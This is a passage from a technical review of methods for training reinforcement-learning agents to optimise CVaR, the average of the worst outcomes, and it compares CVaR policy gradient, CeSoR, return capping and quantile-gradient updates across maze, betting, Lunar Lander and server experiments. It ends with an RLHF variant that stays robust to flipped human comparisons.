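Another reply is to carry the threshold forward, as *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive RL with CVaR* does. With a threshold of 12, the agent still prefers to gamble after a 0, as planned. Its goal of a small shortfall is the same at both stages, and that goal is time-consistent. The agent takes the same actions as the committed agent, but each action now serves the goal it has at the time. The designer gives up CVaR as the goal after the start. The threshold is a fixed number based on the original prospects, and it may be wrong if those prospects change. Below the threshold, the agent cares only about the average, so after a very bad start it may accept a small chance of a much worse return.

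The last option is to accept nested risk. In the two-step example, the agent then always plays safe and never has a reason to change its plan. Someone who has to defend every decision as it happens may find that worth giving up 0.5 of CVaR. The loss in CVaR can be far larger over 250 steps, as the independent fund example shows.

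## What do experiments show about optimising the risk of the total directly?

CVaR policy gradient is a popular method for training an agent to optimise the CVaR of its total return. It leaves the reward as it is and changes which episodes the agent learns from.

### Learning from the worst episodes

Policy gradient methods use a policy with adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, which gives each action a probability. The ordinary version runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the parameters to make the actions from the better ones more likely. The CVaR version, which Tamar and colleagues published in 2015, has four steps:

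1. Run N episodes with the current policy and calculate each return.
2. Find the return q̂ that marks off the worst α share of the batch.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q̂.
4. Make the actions in the remaining episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return is below q̂.

As a formula, the change in the parameters θ follows

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i \le \hat q} (G_i - \hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

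where G_i is the return of episode i. The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the action taken at step t more likely. Since G_i − q̂ is never positive, the update moves the parameters the other way or not at all.

With 400 episodes and α = 5%, the agent learns from 20 episodes and discards 380. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied two problems this causes, one of which is that discarding so much data makes the updates noisy. They prove that if the designer could sample directly from the worst 5% of episodes and knew q̂ exactly, the variance of the update would fall to a twentieth of its original value or less.

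They call the other problem blindness to success. The method discards episodes that end well, whether the agent was lucky or tried something clever. This is most harmful when many episodes share the same lowest return. Every episode the method keeps then has a return of exactly q̂, so the update is zero and the agent stops learning.

If a share β of episodes has the same lowest return, and β is greater than α, the probability of getting unstuck within n further updates is at most

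$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With β = 25%, α = 5% and 400 episodes per batch, this limit is less than one in ten million even after a million updates. With β = 10%, it exceeds 1 after eight updates and so provides no guarantee.

### The guarded maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small maze. The agent gets 16 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short route passes a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard charges a random fee averaging 32 points. The expected fee is 6.4 points, less than the points lost on the extra steps of the long route. But in the worst 5% of trips on the short route, the fee averages about 76 points, so the long route has the higher CVaR.

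Early in training, about 10% of episodes reached the goal by the long route. As the agent learned to avoid the guard, this share rose to as much as 50%, but none of these episodes was ever among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the agent met neither the guard nor the goal in any of the worst episodes in most batches, and each of these episodes scored −32. By the thirtieth batch, about 90% of episodes ended this way. The agent never learned to prefer the long route.

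Their solution, CeSoR, starts training at α = 100%, where CVaR equals the mean, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of the updates, so good episodes count early on. It also makes bad conditions more common in training, for example by making the guard appear more often and charge more. The update corrects for this by weighting the episodes. If the guard appears in 60% of training episodes instead of 20%, each of those episodes counts a third as much.

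The agent learned the long route only when the gradual change in α and the sampler were used together. With only the gradual change in α, it learned the short route, and with only the sampler, it continued to overlook the long one.

### What each agent scored on the other's objective

Greenberg and colleagues also trained agents on the mean return, so their results show how much each kind of training loses on the other's objective. In a driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds, staying close without colliding. At α = 1%, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Standard CVaR policy gradient failed to learn the objective it was given, and its CVaR was worse than that of the agent trained on the mean.

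In the third task, the agent managed servers for an hour at a time. Its cost combined the users' waiting time with the price of the servers, and a sudden peak in demand occurred about once in 72 episodes. The reported percentages give the following costs, with those of the mean-trained agent set to 100:

| Training method | Mean cost | CVaR cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the mean | 100 | 100 |
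| CVaR policy gradient | 160 | 67 |
| CeSoR | 107 | 56 |

The mean-trained agent normally ran four servers and added more during a peak. Standard CVaR policy gradient ran eight at all times. CeSoR normally ran five and added more when necessary. This nearly halved the cost of the worst 1% of hours but raised the average cost by 7%.

That is a very good trade, but it depends on control over the training conditions, as in a simulator. Also, the confidence intervals on the training curves come from resampling episodes, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

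### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

*Return Capping* (Mead and colleagues, 2025) learns from every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. With the right cap, this is the same as the threshold method, and without discounting, each step's reward is the redefined reward that Muni and colleagues use. The agent learns with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm. After each update, the cap moves part of the way towards the value-at-risk of the latest batch, but never below a minimum that the designer sets.

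One test is a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. It can bet any number of eighths of its tokens, and it wins or loses the amount it bets. Three simple policies show how far apart the mean and CVaR can be:

| Bet each time | Average gain | CVaR of the gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 252.4 | −16 |
| One eighth | 8.7 | 1.2 |
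| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Betting everything has by far the highest mean, but it loses all 16 tokens in 74% of episodes.

No multiplier on losses makes a sensible small bet, such as an eighth, the single best policy here. If losses count k times, a bet of b tokens has an expected transformed reward of 0.8b − 0.2kb, which is positive when k is below 4. Winning also leaves the agent with more tokens for later bets, so at any k below 4 it bets everything every time, even when losses count double. When k is above 4, the agent never bets, and when k is exactly 4, all policies tie.

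A curved transform could lead to partial bets, but the designer would have to find a curve that matched the intended CVaR level. *Return Capping* similarly objects that it is hard to quantify how much risk aversion reward shaping produces. The main comparisons in these studies are with agents trained on the original reward or by other CVaR methods, so they don't show how an agent trained on a fixed per-step transform would have scored.

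In the experiment, standard CVaR policy gradient learned to bet almost nothing, which gave a CVaR close to zero. Return capping reached a higher CVaR than both this method and its PPO version.

The paper also made the guarded maze harder by removing the limit of 32 on step penalties. Of six training runs with each method, this many ended with each behaviour:

| Method | Long route | Short route | Did not reach the goal |
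|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR policy gradient with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The difference is large, though it comes from only six runs. It was smaller in a road-navigation task, where the PPO version did about as well as return capping in six of its eight runs. In the other two, it never learned to reach the destination. The main plot leaves those two runs out, so it overstates the PPO version's performance.

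The hardest test was Lunar Lander, a physics simulation in which the agent must land a spacecraft. Landing on the right brought a random bonus with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. The worst 20% of these bonuses average −70, so a cautious agent should land on the left, which return capping learned to do. The PPO version also landed on the left, but was so cautious that it scored lower.

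The paper also tested a method from *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), which mixes a mean-trained policy with one that learns to be cautious. This can save a lot of training when the two policies mostly choose the same actions, as in a maze where the safe route differs from the mean-optimal policy only in its first move. In Lunar Lander, where the two policies favour opposite sides, the mixture ended up with the mean-trained policy.

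### Learning from quantiles as well

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, January 2026) keeps the standard CVaR update and adds a second that can learn from all episodes. The second update tracks the risk level, which works for value-at-risk but not for CVaR. For each episode, the method draws a random level below α and trains the policy to raise the quantile at that level. CVaR is the average of those quantiles, so the second update aims on average to raise CVaR. Whether the quantile updates always converge to the best policy is still unknown.

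The paper compares the methods in three tasks, with ten training runs each and only 20 episodes per update. In the maze, α was 10%, so standard CVaR policy gradient had two episodes to learn from at each update, and it failed. Return capping earned high returns but didn't find the safe route in every run. The new method found it quickly and consistently.

In Lunar Lander, only the new method came close to always landing on the left, and it had the highest CVaR at 20%. In the last task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart for up to 300 steps, with a reward of 1 per step. To the right of a certain point, each reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 10. An agent that balanced the pole there for the whole episode would still average 300, but its CVaR would be only about 58. Return capping often failed to avoid this region. Standard CVaR policy gradient avoided it but learned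 slowly, while the new method avoided it and learned faster.

Return capping did worse in these tests than in the paper that introduced it, perhaps partly because the implementation differed. The 2026 paper used a simpler learning algorithm than PPO for nearly all the methods to keep the comparison fair, and warns that its results may differ from earlier ones. These two papers don't show which method would be better with a well-tuned algorithm and larger batches.

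Only the maze required the agent to give up some average return for safety. The paper's version of Lunar Lander has zero-mean noise and no bonus of 70, so landing on the left does not lower the average return. In the pole task, staying out of the noisy region does not lower it either. These two tasks test whether an agent can learn to avoid variation, but not how well it balances risk against return.

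### Does seeing the accumulated reward help?

The methods differ in what the policy can see when it chooses an action:

| Method | What the policy sees |
|---|---|
| CeSoR | The current observation |
| Return capping | The state and the accumulated reward |
| Added quantile updates | The current state |
| Value iteration and Q-learning by Muni and colleagues | The state and the amount still needed |

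The method with quantile updates tracks earnings during training to work out the risk level at each step, but its policy acts without that information.

None of these studies tests the same method with and without accumulated reward as an input, so they don't show how much this information helps. Most of the tasks would be poor tests of this, because the intended cautious behaviour is to take the long route or land on the left, whatever the agent has earned so far. The betting game is an exception, but there the number of tokens already reveals the agent's winnings.

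Muni and colleagues tested their methods on a grid where a robot had to get past craters to reach a goal. The penalty was 1 for each step and 10 for each crater, and the robot sometimes slipped in an unintended direction. They used value iteration, which requires a model of the environment, and Q-learning, which learns from experience. They ran each ten times, then simulated 10,000 episodes for each policy at levels of α from 1% to 100%.

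At low α, both methods achieved a higher CVaR than the mean-optimal policy, and the robot entered fewer craters as α fell. The methods agreed closely except at α between 50% and 60%, where the best route changes from a corridor near the craters to a longer, safer path. Q-learning was less consistent there, which makes sense because two routes of nearly equal value are hard to tell apart from samples.

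The experiment is good evidence that the redefined reward works when the agent can store a separate value for every situation. But the only comparison was with a mean-optimal policy, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from aiming for CVaR and how much from seeing the accumulated reward. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method works with neural networks.

### When the reward comes from human comparisons

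Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and the system infers a reward from their choices. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) combines this with CVaR and allows for an adversary who flips some of the choices. Ni and Lai tested the method on a small artificial problem, not on a language model.

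In this setting, each step has a hidden reward, which is a weighted sum of known features, and the return is the total reward over the episode. After each episode, a person compares it with a fixed reference episode. The agent estimates the weights from these comparisons and then plans to maximise the CVaR of the return. Because it never observes the true rewards, it uses the estimated weights to track its accumulated reward.

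CVaR makes wrong answers more harmful because it counts an episode in the worst α share up to 1/α times as heavily as the mean does. At α = 5%, an error in such an episode's estimated reward can have up to 20 times its usual effect. To limit this harm, the method gives less weight to comparisons that involve features it has little data on, where one false answer could change the estimate most.

Ni and Lai measure success by regret, the gap between the best possible CVaR and that of the policy in use, added up over all K episodes. If the agent knows how the environment works, the main terms of their upper limit on regret are

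$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features, C is the largest number of answers the adversary can flip, and κ is a lower limit on how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. Lowering α from 20% to 5% doubles the first term, which comes from ordinary uncertainty, but quadruples the second, which comes from false answers.

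The test problem had two steps, nine possible first choices and four outcomes, with α = 20%. Over 6,000 episodes with up to 20 flipped answers, the weighted method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on how the adversary chose its targets. A version that gave every comparison the same weight had about twice as much, between 5,367 and 5,505. The weighted method had lower regret in all ten paired trials for each kind of attack.

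A third version, which ignored the possibility of false answers, sometimes had even lower regret, but its confidence region for the true reward became unreliable as the adversary flipped more answers. In every trial with 80 flips, the region failed to contain the true reward throughout training. The experiment therefore supports using the weighting to reduce the regret that comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't show that having the guarantee improves results in practice.

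Applying this to a chatbot would be much harder. The method assumes the designer knows the relevant features and a limit on the number of false answers. The test found the best policy by checking every possibility. The record of accumulated reward would matter only in conversations with several scored answers.

### Samples, extra state and the threshold

Training for a rare tail requires a lot of experience. In the road-navigation test for *Return Capping*, α was 5%, and standard CVaR policy gradient used 6,000 steps per update where return capping used 1,000. With the same total experience, policy gradient could make only 66 updates, compared with 400 for return capping. Learning from every episode reduces the amount of experience needed, but the agent still has to encounter the rare events. In the server task, a batch of 400 episodes contained only five or six peaks in demand on average,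 unless a sampler added more.

Checking the result also takes many episodes. With 10,000 test episodes, an estimate of CVaR at 1% is an average of only the worst 100 returns. A designer comparing two policies may need far more test episodes for CVaR than for the mean.

Tracking accumulated reward makes the problem larger. Muni and colleagues used about 5,000 values for the amount still needed, which made their table of estimates about 5,000 times the ordinary size. Updating the whole table from each transition reduces the experience needed, but not the memory or computation. A neural network needs only one extra input, but it may not learn to use that input well. In the maze experiments for *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, a method that relied on a prediction from accumulated reward improved at first and then failed. The paper suggests that the prediction was too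 hard to learn reliably.

Finding the threshold can also require extra training. For return capping, a safe minimum is the CVaR of any policy the designer already knows, because this can't exceed the value-at-risk of the best policy. In the betting game, never betting gives a minimum of 0. In Lunar Lander, a minimum based on a very cautious policy didn't work consistently, so the paper used the CVaR of a policy trained to maximise the mean return. Training that policy took 400,000 steps, on top of the 1.5 million for return capping.

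Even knowing the right threshold doesn't guarantee success. In the guarded mazes, setting the minimum cap to the value-at-risk of the best policy gave worse results than setting it to a low value. The agent settled on the short route, which is easier to learn, and never discovered the long one. With a low cap, the length of the route made no difference to the agent's reward at first, so it explored enough to find the long route. The theoretically correct value worked best in the betting game and the road-navigation task, although the choice made little difference on the roads. A designer facing a new task may therefore have to try several minimum caps and train a new agent for each.
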